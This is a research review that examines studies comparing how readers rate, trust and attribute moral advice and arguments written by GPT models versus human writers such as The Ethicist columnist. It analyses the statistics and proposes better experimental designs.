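The objection about student authors doesn't apply to studies of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took 20 dilemmas from the column and compared Appiah's published replies with GPT-4's.

In one of them, a man has a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a doctor who works long hours, has believed for 15 years that he is a consultant. He wants to know whether to confess. GPT-4 wrote that he might have wanted to be loved for himself and not his money, but that his spouse had never been able to make an informed choice about how hard to work. It encouraged him to tell the truth.

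To match Appiah's style, Terwiesch and Meincke gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate and adjusted their instructions until the format matched. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. All 20 columns appeared after OpenAI had finished training this version of GPT-4, so it could not have memorized Appiah's answers to them.

The readers were 100 people recruited online, 90 MBA students at the Wharton School and 18 experts, of whom 13 were academics, four were pastors and one was a rabbi. They had to imagine that the dilemma was their own, and they were not told who had written the replies. Some rated single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale, while others saw both replies and picked the more useful one.

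| Readers | Appiah's average rating | GPT-4's average rating | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Only the 60% differed significantly from an even split. The ratings are almost identical, though a modest difference is possible. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reanalysed them in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* and estimated that the true gap was between 0.26 points in Appiah's favour and 0.48 points in GPT-4's.

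The experts' results are much less certain, because only six experts rated single replies and about a dozen chose between replies. Their choices are consistent with experts preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time. This small group showed no sign of finding GPT-4 less useful than Appiah, but that isn't enough to conclude that ethicists find it as useful.

Averages also favour advice that offends nobody. If half of all readers rate a reply 7 and half rate it 1, it averages 4 and scores below a blander reply that everyone rates 5. Yet the first reply might be more useful to someone who needs a new way of looking at a problem. Terwiesch and Meincke raise this concern themselves and add that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 to be agreeable. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that Appiah similarly attributed the result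 to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average".

Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues got a more favourable result for a later model, GPT-4o. They first found that people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary Americans, then had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, GPT-4o was rated higher than Appiah on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance.

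Scientific American reported that Dillion and colleagues concluded that LLMs had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. It also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who urged caution about such research. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the raters were members of the public. They can say which advice seems wiser to them, but they may miss a subtle mistake that a specialist would catch. Meincke and colleagues add that some of the columns were published before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may already have seen Appiah's answers.

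The two sets of results don't establish that the reply about style is right. GPT-4 had to write like Appiah and only tied with him, but the models, the dilemmas and the questions also differed, and any of these could explain why GPT-4o did better.

All these blind comparisons measure how readers respond to the text itself. They can't show a bias for or against AI if readers believe that a person wrote everything. Suspicion may still have had a small effect, since some of the Wharton experts and MBA students emailed to say they suspected that AI had written some of the advice, and Garcia and colleagues found that readers agree more with answers they take to be human. The comparisons also pitted GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded, against particular human writers, so the results don't show how readers would rate a current model's advice.

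### Before and after seeing the advice

In a newer experiment, also reported in the 2026 paper, Meincke and colleagues told some readers who had written the advice. They assigned 642 people recruited online to one of three groups and showed each person five of the 20 dilemmas.

The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read both Appiah's and GPT-4's advice, correctly labeled, and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

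The experiment can't establish that people trust AI more as they see more of its guidance, though Knowledge at Wharton presents the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as a sign that they do. Each person took part in only one group, so the experiment didn't track changes in anyone's trust. The groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second judged which of two texts was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's advice about the trust fund more useful and still want to talk to a person about their marriage. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain some of the rise.

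On four of the dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were about leaving belongings on a beach to hold a spot, paying a reward for a stolen bike, paying to enter a site linked to the Confederacy, and using ChatGPT for administrative work. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these were among the less emotional dilemmas, and that Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 had been abstract. So people seem to have been responding to the quality of the advice, not just growing used to the idea of an AI adviser.

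Comparing the second and third groups better isolates the effect of the source labels, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Showing the sources reduced the share of choices for GPT-4 by 6.9 percentage points.

Participants in these two groups also rated each piece of advice on a seven-point scale. The averages below come from the paper's statistical model.

| Advice | Source hidden | Source shown | Change |
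|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah's | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4's | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |

The gap between Appiah's and GPT-4's ratings changed by a statistically significant amount when the labels appeared, but the drop in GPT-4's ratings was not significant on its own. The data are therefore compatible with a human premium (readers giving Appiah extra credit) and no AI penalty (readers marking GPT-4 down). Zhang and Gosline found much the same with advertisements.

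As in that experiment, every label was true, so the premium was measured only on Appiah's texts and the penalty only on GPT-4's. Readers also saw the two pieces of advice side by side, which may have encouraged them to compare the authors. Some of the premium could also be respect for Appiah's expertise in ethics, which readers might not extend to an ordinary person who gave the same advice.

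## Agreement with moral arguments that readers believe an AI wrote

In most blind comparisons, readers assumed that people had written everything, as nearly all participants did in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Readers might respond differently if they know that an AI may be the author, even if they aren't told which texts it wrote. In early 2024, Garcia and colleagues tested readers who knew that an AI had written some of the answers and had to guess which ones.

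### Sixty scenarios and two models

The 60 scenarios came from a 2004 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Some are non-moral, such as whether it is appropriate to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. The others are either impersonal moral scenarios, like the trolley problem, or personal ones, like the footbridge version, which requires pushing the victim.

Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a written justification. Two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, both now several generations old, answered each scenario 30 times. Garcia and colleagues discarded answers without a definite yes or no, then mixed each model's answers with the human ones to make two sets. They gave the davinci-002 set to 77 readers and the davinci-003 set to 76, and each reader judged about 45 answers. Another 77 readers judged a third set, in which the researchers had disguised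 the AI's answers.

Readers earned five cents for each correct guess about the author. They guessed right 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% in the davinci-003 set, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot.

### Two opposite preferences

Garcia and colleagues compared agreement with human and AI answers twice, first grouping the answers by their true author and then by the author each reader had guessed. The table gives the size of each preference as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in mean agreement measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

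| Scenarios | Sorted by true author | Sorted by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Humans preferred, 0.58 | Humans preferred, 0.67 |
| Impersonal moral | No significant preference, 0.19 | Humans preferred, 0.31 |
| Personal moral | AI preferred, 0.49 | Humans preferred, 0.50 |

The opposite preferences in the bottom row can coexist because readers guessed wrong about roughly a third of the answers.

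That row also pools two groups of readers who behaved quite differently. Here are the results for personal dilemmas in each set, including the disguised one:

| Set | Preference for AI, by true author | Preference for humans, by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 0.31, not significant | 0.84 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.11, not significant |
| davinci-002, disguised | 0.10, not significant | 0.40 |

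No single set showed a significant result for both preferences. Readers clearly preferred the AI's answers only in the davinci-003 set, where it made little difference who they thought had written them. Garcia and colleagues calculated that the davinci-003 data are about six times as likely if guessed authorship made no difference as if it did. The claim that people prefer an AI's moral reasoning but mark down whatever they think an AI wrote therefore relies on combining one group's result with another's.

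Readers may still have been biased against AI in the davinci-003 set. They liked that model's answers and usually recognized them, so the answers they marked "AI" included many that they were inclined to agree with. Distrust of AI could have offset that advantage and left no visible gap. One could test this by comparing the davinci-003 answers that readers recognized with those they took for human work.

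### Agreeing with the verdict

Readers may have preferred the AI in personal dilemmas because they agreed with its verdicts. The agreement score counts the verdict as much as the justification, and davinci-003 refused to sacrifice people in these dilemmas more often than the human writers did. Most people also refuse, so many readers would have agreed with its verdicts whatever they thought of its reasons. This is a simpler explanation than the one Garcia and colleagues suggest, which is that readers preferred the AI because its answers seemed more carefully reasoned.

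As a hypothetical example, suppose that every reader opposes pushing the man off the bridge, that 70% of the human answers and 90% of the model's answers oppose it, and that readers like the justifications equally. Readers would agree with the model's verdicts 20 percentage points more often than with the human ones, and the model's combined score would be 10 points higher, even though no reader thought the model reasoned better.

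Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the answers as utilitarian or deontological, which makes this hard to determine. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), described the models as much more utilitarian than humans in these dilemmas. The published version reports that the models were no more utilitarian than humans, and that davinci-003 was less utilitarian.

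### Shorter answers with typos

The human answers were shorter than the AI's and had more spelling mistakes. To remove these clues, Garcia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three real human answers to imitate and had it rewrite davinci-002's answers in one or two simple sentences of under 120 characters, with an occasional typo. GPT-3.5 added so many typos that the researchers had to correct about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers then matched the human ones in length and number of mistakes.

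The disguise made the AI harder to detect in all three kinds of scenario. In personal dilemmas, the share of correct guesses fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Readers still agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that the disguise had no substantial effect on this bias, but the evidence for that is weak. The bias remained with the disguise, but in personal dilemmas the gap fell from 0.84 to 0.40, so the disguise may have cut it by half. The test comparing the two sets narrowly missed significance, and its result was about as likely if the disguise had reduced the bias as if it hadn't.

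### Words that sound like an AI

Readers in the two main sets were more likely to guess "human" when an answer was short, contained typos or used the first person, but none of these features affected whether they agreed with it. Typos influenced guesses even in the disguised set, where they no longer helped distinguish human answers from AI ones.

Garcia and colleagues trained a program to predict readers' responses from the wording of the answers, then measured how much each word contributed to its predictions.

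| Words | What they predicted |
|---|---|
| "appropriate", "additionally", "reason" | A guess of "AI" in the main sets |
| "save", "sacrificing", "choice", "killing" | A guess of "AI" in the disguised set |
| "lives", "save", "deaths" | Disagreement |
| "murder" | Agreement |

The models tended to repeat the question, so the word "appropriate" was a sign that a model had written the text. When a scenario asked about abandoning a man in need to protect a car's leather seats, davinci-003 began, "it is not appropriate to leave this man by the side of the road". A newer model might not write like this, so the particular words reflect GPT-3.5's habits and what readers in 2024 had noticed about them.

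Readers treated the cost-benefit words as a sign of AI authorship, even though these models were no more utilitarian than people. They seem to have had a stereotype of a machine that counts lives. But the words don't explain why readers disagreed. "Deaths" and "lives" appear mostly in answers to personal dilemmas, where readers often reject the sacrifice itself. A reader who objects to killing one patient to save five others will disagree with an answer full of those words without objecting to the words.

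Mistaken ideas about how AI writes can persist because readers rarely learn whether they have correctly guessed who wrote a text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. Readers who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Those who got feedback after each guess became more accurate and largely stopped showing this pattern.

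### Disagreeing first and guessing afterwards

Readers agreed less with arguments they guessed an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as an anti-AI bias, meaning that readers agree less because they believe an AI is the author. But readers may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed with the argument.

The invented example below shows that this alone could produce both opposite preferences. Readers judge 100 AI answers and 100 human answers purely on their content, and agree with 60 of the AI's and 50 of the humans'. They then guess who wrote each answer. When they agree with an answer, they guess "AI" for 60% of the AI's answers and 20% of the human ones. When they disagree, those shares rise to 90% and 50%.

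| Answer and response | Number | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer, reader agrees | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| AI's answer, reader disagrees | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Human answer, reader agrees | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Human answer, reader disagrees | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 107 | 93 |

These readers agreed with 46 of the 107 answers they attributed to an AI (43%) and 64 of the 93 they attributed to humans (69%). This 26-point gap against the AI appeared even though beliefs about the author had no influence on anyone's agreement. The readers also agreed with more of the answers the AI actually wrote (60%) than of those humans wrote (50%), and about 69% of their guesses about authorship were right, much as in the real experiment.

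People make such guesses about political accounts on social media. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, asked 656 people to tell automated Twitter accounts from human ones. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans. *Disagree?* (2021), with 151 participants, reports a similar tendency to see opponents as bots, though only in a subgroup of Twitter users. Participants had their political views before they saw the accounts, so their guesses can't have caused the disagreement. However, bots have a reputation for manipulation that an AI answering a dilemma may not have.

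How much readers like a text can also affect whether they think an AI wrote it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, non-expert readers were more likely to think a human wrote a poem when it was by an AI than when it was by a well-known poet, partly because they liked the AI poems better.

*Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (Oliveira, Brands and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence closer to moral reasoning. In three experiments in the first half of 2023, a total of 200 people read short written impressions of someone's behaviour and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that an AI had written each one. Some behaviours concerned competence, such as solving a crossword, and others concerned morality, such as shaving one's head when a partner needed cancer treatment. ChatGPT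 wrote all the texts in two experiments, and two volunteers wrote all of them in the other.

Across the three experiments, people thought an AI more likely to have written the texts about good performance (4.78) than the texts about good deeds (3.97). Real differences between human and AI writing can't explain this, because every text within an experiment had the same kind of author. People seem to have started from a belief about what an AI can judge. When asked directly, they also rated AI as less capable of judging morality than competence.

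Readers who think moral insight is a human ability may conclude that a person wrote any justification they find insightful. But Oliveira and colleagues didn't ask whether readers agreed with the texts, and they found no significant difference between bad performance and bad deeds (4.16 and 4.31). Two of the samples were also small, with 20 and 40 of the researchers' acquaintances. The result makes it plausible that readers guess authorship from moral content, but it only weakly supports applying the idea to dilemmas about killing.

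### Favouring one's own group

Garcia and colleagues suggest in-group bias as an explanation. People tend to favour members of their own group, and psychologists have found that merely sorting people into categories can produce this bias. Readers may treat "human" as their group and "AI" as the other. The bias might be stronger in ethics, where people's core values are at stake and many think a machine can't be a moral agent. Because this explanation doesn't depend on any feature of GPT-3.5, Garcia and colleagues expect newer models to show the same gap in agreement between arguments readers attribute to humans and those they attribute to AI, though they say this needs testing.

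In-group bias could link disagreeing with an argument to guessing that an AI wrote it, whichever came first. It could make readers reject an argument because they think an AI wrote it, or make them credit a good argument to their own side. Garcia and colleagues suggest something like the second when they say that readers deny LLMs authorship of work they like. They add that agreeing with a machine on a moral question may be uncomfortable, and deciding that a human wrote the answer would remove the discomfort. In that case the agreement comes first, as in the invented example.

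People also don't always resist an opponent they think is an AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate political and social questions online with either a person or GPT-4. Participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards, although the estimate was imprecise. Salvi and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction here too. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may conclude from a well-written argument that a machine produced it. A general preference for one's own kind wouldn't predict the result in either case.

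Experiments that assign the belief give better evidence that it can lower ratings. In *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, Proksch and colleagues (2024) put different authors' names on identical texts, some of them on moral topics, and readers rated the texts lower when the name was ChatGPT. The researchers who studied poetry ran a similar second experiment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that readers rated the poems higher if they believed a human, rather than an AI, had written them, whoever the real author was. So in poetry, belief and ratings seem to influence each other, and the same may be true in ethics.

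### Separating the two explanations

One experiment could measure how readers' prior views and an argument's authorship label each affect their agreement with it. Researchers would first ask people whether they would push the man off the bridge in the trolley problem. Later they would show each person one of two arguments, for or against pushing, matched in length and style. They would randomly assign a third of the readers to see a human label, a third an AI label and a third no label.

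Comparing the two labelled groups would show whether readers' beliefs about who wrote an argument change how much they agree with it. If readers agree less with the same argument under the AI label, their disagreement can't have caused the belief, because the researchers supplied it. The unlabelled group would guess the author, which would show whether disagreement affects what readers believe about authorship. If people who would push guess "AI" more often for the argument against pushing, and people who wouldn't push guess it more often for the argument in favour, then readers are attributing arguments they disagree with to AI.

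If only the unlabelled group showed an effect, the gap that Garcia and colleagues found would probably be a bias in how readers guess who wrote an argument. If the labels had an effect, that would establish an anti-AI bias but not its motive, since readers might think AI is incompetent at ethics without seeing it as a rival group. Researchers could test the in-group explanation by adding a label that names a human from a group the reader dislikes. If in-group loyalty explains the bias, that label should also lower agreement.

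## Trust in human and AI advisers who give the same moral advice

Garcia and colleagues left readers to guess who had written each answer. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, instead randomly assigned a human or an AI adviser in two of four studies with a total of 2,604 people in the UK. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four. They asked mostly about the adviser rather than the advice, so the answers are limited evidence of how people judge moral reasoning.

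### An expert or a machine

The first study had 1,008 participants after exclusions, and each considered two of four dilemmas. In two, killing one person is the means of saving the others: smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar, and crashing into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more. In the other two, the death is a side effect: diverting poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one person, and redirecting a submarine's oxygen away from one unconscious person to a level with more people.

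Participants gave their own opinion, then read an adviser's recommendation with a one-sentence justification. The utilitarian adviser recommended the sacrifice, arguing that ethics involves thinking about the greater good and that killing one person here would have better consequences overall. The deontological adviser rejected it, arguing that killing is simply wrong and that the duty not to kill applies even when killing would do some good. Each participant saw one utilitarian and one deontological adviser, on different types of dilemma, and the two were either both human or both AIs.

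The advice was identical in the two conditions, but the descriptions of the advisers differed by more than the words "human" and "AI". Participants read that the human advisers were experts who drew on extensive training and their knowledge of ethics and similar cases, while the AI advisers drew on recent advances in machine learning. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be respect for training. Myers and Everett avoided presenting the AI as ChatGPT because they didn't want people to think too much about a tool not designed to give ethical advice.

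Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and said they would place more blame on someone who followed their advice. The table gives these gaps in standard deviations for this study and a second one described below.

| Question | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy is the adviser? | 0.41 lower for AI | 0.44 lower for AI |
| Would you trust the adviser on other issues? | 0.50 lower for AI | 0.50 lower for AI |
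| How much would you blame someone who followed the advice? | 0.24 higher for AI | 0.21 higher for AI |

These figures are calculated from the published test statistics. Myers and Everett report standardized coefficients of 0.12, 0.25 and −0.22 for the first study, but those seem to describe one combination of advice and dilemma rather than the average across all combinations. Participants trusted the human more, but the gaps are small to medium by the usual conventions, and participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

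### Trust among people who agree

People trust advisers who agree with them, so Myers and Everett scored how closely each piece of advice matched the participant's own opinion. This agreement predicted trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human or AI. But people who agreed equally with the advice still trusted the adviser less if it was an AI. The gap was about 0.46 standard deviations in the side-effect dilemmas and 0.23 in the dilemmas about smothering and crashing, where the killing is most direct.

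Whether participants agreed with the advice also partly explains how they responded to utilitarian advisers. About 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% in the others. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers more than deontological ones in the side-effect dilemmas and less in the others. Once Myers and Everett took agreement into account, participants trusted deontological advisers slightly more in both types of dilemma.

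In the first study, the gap in trust between human and AI advisers did not differ significantly between utilitarian and non-utilitarian advice. In the second, after controlling for agreement, recommending a killing for the greater good reduced trust in the human adviser more than in the AI. The University of Kent's summary of this research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, is therefore easy to misread where it says that people trust AI advisers less than humans particularly when the AI's advice is utilitarian.

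The utilitarian AI can be the least trusted adviser even if the AI label lowers trust less for utilitarian advice than for deontological advice. Suppose people rate their trust in a human deontologist at 5.0, a human utilitarian at 4.4, an AI deontologist at 4.5 and an AI utilitarian at 4.1. The AI label then lowers trust by 0.5 for deontological advice but by only 0.3 for utilitarian advice. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI might therefore be useful for raising utilitarian options that a human adviser would hesitate to mention for fear of looking callous.

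### Good advice as a fluke

At the end of each dilemma, participants said whether they expected the same adviser to agree with them on a different kind of moral problem. The more they had agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again. With an AI adviser, more agreement went with a lower expectation of agreeing again. Myers and Everett conclude that people are more likely to treat good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

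Two people might both think it would be wrong to smother the baby, and both read advice that says so. One believes a human expert wrote it and concludes that the expert has sound values, and so would probably also give good advice about an ageing parent or a dishonest colleague. The other believes an AI wrote it and thinks the AI got this case right, but learns little about how it would handle the next one. They could think equally well of the argument and still trust the adviser to different degrees.

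The effect was weak in the first study (a standardized coefficient of 0.10) and clearer in the second (0.19). The evidence is also indirect, because nobody asked participants whether the AI had been lucky. The question, as published, was whether the advice would "again match" the participant's view, which makes little sense to someone who has just disagreed with the advice.

Participants also rated the adviser's trustworthiness before they predicted future agreement, so people who had already given the AI a low rating may have adjusted their predictions to match. Expected agreement was associated with higher trust, but it can't account for the whole gap. In the first study, people who disagreed with the advice and didn't expect consistent agreement in future still trusted humans more than AIs.

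### A machine that counts lives

A participant might call good AI advice a fluke because they think AI is erratic, or because they think it has consistent moral views that differ from theirs and happened to give the same answer this time. The remaining studies offer evidence on which of these two beliefs people hold.

The second study, with 1,030 participants, kept the dilemmas about the baby and the motorcyclist but replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices between helping strangers and helping someone with a closer connection to the person choosing. Janet has planned to volunteer for a week rebuilding houses, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Simon can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. These problems are much closer to ordinary life than trolley cases. Participants trusted the AI less here too, by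 about 0.39 standard deviations after controlling for agreement.

Participants also reported being more surprised by deontological advice from an AI than from a human, and by utilitarian advice from a human than from an AI. People generally trusted advisers less when the advice surprised them. But an AI gained little from giving expected advice, since the human advantage in trust was largest when neither adviser's recommendation was surprising.

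In Myers and Everett's last two studies, 3a and 3b, participants saw how several unnamed advisers answered three versions of a dilemma, rated the advisers' trustworthiness, and only then learned that at least one was an AI. In study 3a, with 189 participants, all the advisers began by opposing the killing of the baby. One never changed its answer, one approved the killing when it would save 100 people instead of five, and one approved it when the father would use a pillow instead of his hand.

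Myers and Everett expected people to trust the adviser who responded to the number of lives, since that number is at least relevant. Instead, people trusted the adviser whose advice never changed, and thought that adviser the most likely to be human. They thought the adviser swayed by the pillow was the most likely to be an AI, which suggests they see AI as erratic. But the unchanging adviser always took the deontological view, and most participants opposed killing the baby even to save 100 people, so the study couldn't separate a preference for consistency from a preference for that view.

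Study 3b, with 377 participants, added a consistent utilitarian, an adviser who always recommended the sacrifice. In the new dilemma, an armed man has planted explosives at a small company and will call off the explosion only if James kills a colleague. The irrelevant change replaced James with Julie, and the relevant one raised the number of people saved from five to 1,000. Of the four advisers, 48.5% of participants chose the consistent utilitarian as the most likely to be an AI, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The largest share, 38.2%, thought the consistent deontologist was the most likely to be human.

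When the fourth adviser was available, people expected an AI to be more like a strict utilitarian than a machine that makes random errors. Myers and Everett suggest that this expectation may partly explain why people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray attributed that aversion to machines' lack of a full mind.

If that is right, people who favour the sacrifice should trust AI advisers relatively more, because they would expect to agree with them. The analyses of agreement in the first two studies in effect test this by comparing trust according to participants' own views, the advice they received, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI. They found no significant difference. There is good evidence that people expect an AI to give utilitarian advice, but much less evidence that this is why they distrust it.

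### Twelve countries

All of these participants lived in the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extended the comparison to 6,896 people in 12 countries and again found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. It reports that this preference was especially strong for utilitarian advice, a pattern the British studies did not clearly find. A few countries with large gaps could produce the overall result even if people in the other countries trusted the two advisers equally.

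The participants tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice even though they trusted it less, and they did so more when the advice was deontological. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers persuaded people.

### Able or well-meaning

A single question about trustworthiness mixes judgments of an adviser's competence and good intentions, which don't always go together. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) measured these separately, as capacity trust and moral trust. When advisers recommended taking action, people had more capacity trust in the robot than in the human (averages of 5.15 and 4.66 on a scale that runs up to 7). When advisers recommended doing nothing, people had slightly more capacity trust in the human (4.19 and 3.86), although that difference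 could be due to chance. People who distrust a machine's moral advice therefore don't necessarily think the machine is incompetent.

Some participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, trusted the AI's information more than its moral advice. One thought the AI probably had decent information but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Another found it "useful for intel" but not for advice. A third objected that it "only sees the end goal", which is close to the strict utilitarian the British participants had in mind. Participants often refused to give the AI credit even when its advice matched their own thinking.

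Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), found that people trusted an AI more if it became more intelligent, even though intelligence isn't what they think AI lacks. The paper reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, who began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. Participants were told that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

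Participants rated the moral competence and moral motivation of Tom or OmegaAI on a seven-point scale before and after the breakthrough. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The changes below are in points on that scale.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
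|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |

People can reasonably expect a more intelligent system to know more about moral norms, but they have less reason to expect it to care more about people, because being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. AI safety researchers call this the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett give the analogy of an intelligent psychopath who understands moral rules but isn't motivated to follow them. They accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

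OmegaAI was rated 1.8 points less trustworthy than Tom at first and equally trustworthy by the end. Real systems don't start out with very low intelligence and become superhuman overnight, so the size of this change is weak evidence about actual chatbots. Still, the result suggests that the gap in trust between human and AI advisers could narrow as AI gains a reputation for intelligence, even if the advice stays the same. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes made an AI seem more dangerous, sometimes made it seem less dangerous, and sometimes had no effect on perceived danger.

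### Empathy in advice about a breakup

Participants in the trust studies read one sentence and answered questions about its author, while those in the two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* read longer advice and answered questions mainly about qualities they could look for in the text. The advice was for a friend whose relationship might be ending because of cheating or a move abroad. People wrote half the texts, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which made it easier to present any of them as a person's work.

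In the first experiment, 641 people read five texts each. Some were told that humans wrote the texts, some that an AI did, and some nothing about the author. They used a five-point scale to rate how satisfied they would be with the advice and how much it showed three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognizing what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is wanting to help.

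| Rating and actual author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction, GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy, human | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Cognitive empathy, GPT-4 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy, human | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Emotional empathy, GPT-4 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy, human | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.86 |
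| Motivational empathy, GPT-4 | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.13 |

None of the label effects met the researchers' significance threshold of *p* < .01. The closest was the effect on satisfaction (*p* = .038). Who actually wrote the text mattered more, and GPT-4's texts scored 0.44 points higher on satisfaction than people's. People's texts scored slightly higher on emotional empathy, but the difference was not significant.

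These results do not prove that labels have no effect. The AI label has the lowest average in every row, which is consistent with a small AI penalty, but the rows are not independent because the same people gave all four ratings. For satisfaction with GPT-4's texts, the AI penalty would be 0.17 and the human premium 0.05, whereas Meincke and colleagues found the clearer change in ratings of the human's advice.

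The experiment also excluded many participants, which could distort the comparison. The researchers removed 288 of the original 931 people for misremembering their instructions, and the remaining groups were uneven, with 268 people under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 without a label. If the groups began at similar sizes, most of the people removed had seen no label or a human one. Those who remained in these two groups may have been more attentive than the AI group, or different in some other way.

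A second experiment had 500 people and no unlabelled group. Overall, the experiments found little evidence of bias against the AI label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* describes a study by Rubin and colleagues (2025) that found a clearer bias. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and waited for a reply. They perceived less empathy in the reply when they believed an AI wrote it, mainly because they thought the author didn't share their feelings or care about them. These participants were receiving support themselves, while the breakup advice was for somebody else. Whether an author really cares probably matters more to someone who needs comforting than to someone grading the text.

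### Paying to punish

The gap in blame was the smallest of the three in the British trust studies, and participants only said how they would react to an imagined person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people would act on such a judgment when it cost them money. Some participants made a selfish or generous decision after reading advice from a human or an AI, or after no advice. Other participants, the evaluators, could then give up some of their own money to punish the decision-makers.

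Leib and colleagues expected people who followed selfish advice from an AI to be punished more heavily than people who followed selfish advice from a human. They reasoned that a human adviser would take on some of the responsibility, and that an AI would take on less because it seems to have no intentions of its own. Evaluators did hold selfish people more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but they did not punish them more.

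The content of the advice did affect punishment. Evaluators punished selfish people less if an adviser had encouraged selfishness and more if the adviser had encouraged generosity, compared with selfish people who had received no advice. They punished generous decisions very little.

Both sets of results suggest that people hold someone more accountable for following an AI's advice than a human's, though Leib and colleagues found no sign that this affects what people do about it. Neither is evidence that people think the AI's reasoning is worse. Someone could find two identical arguments equally convincing and still think that a person who relied on an AI has nobody to share the responsibility with. They could also think it careless to rely on an AI for a moral decision, however good its argument was this time.

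### Judging the argument or the adviser

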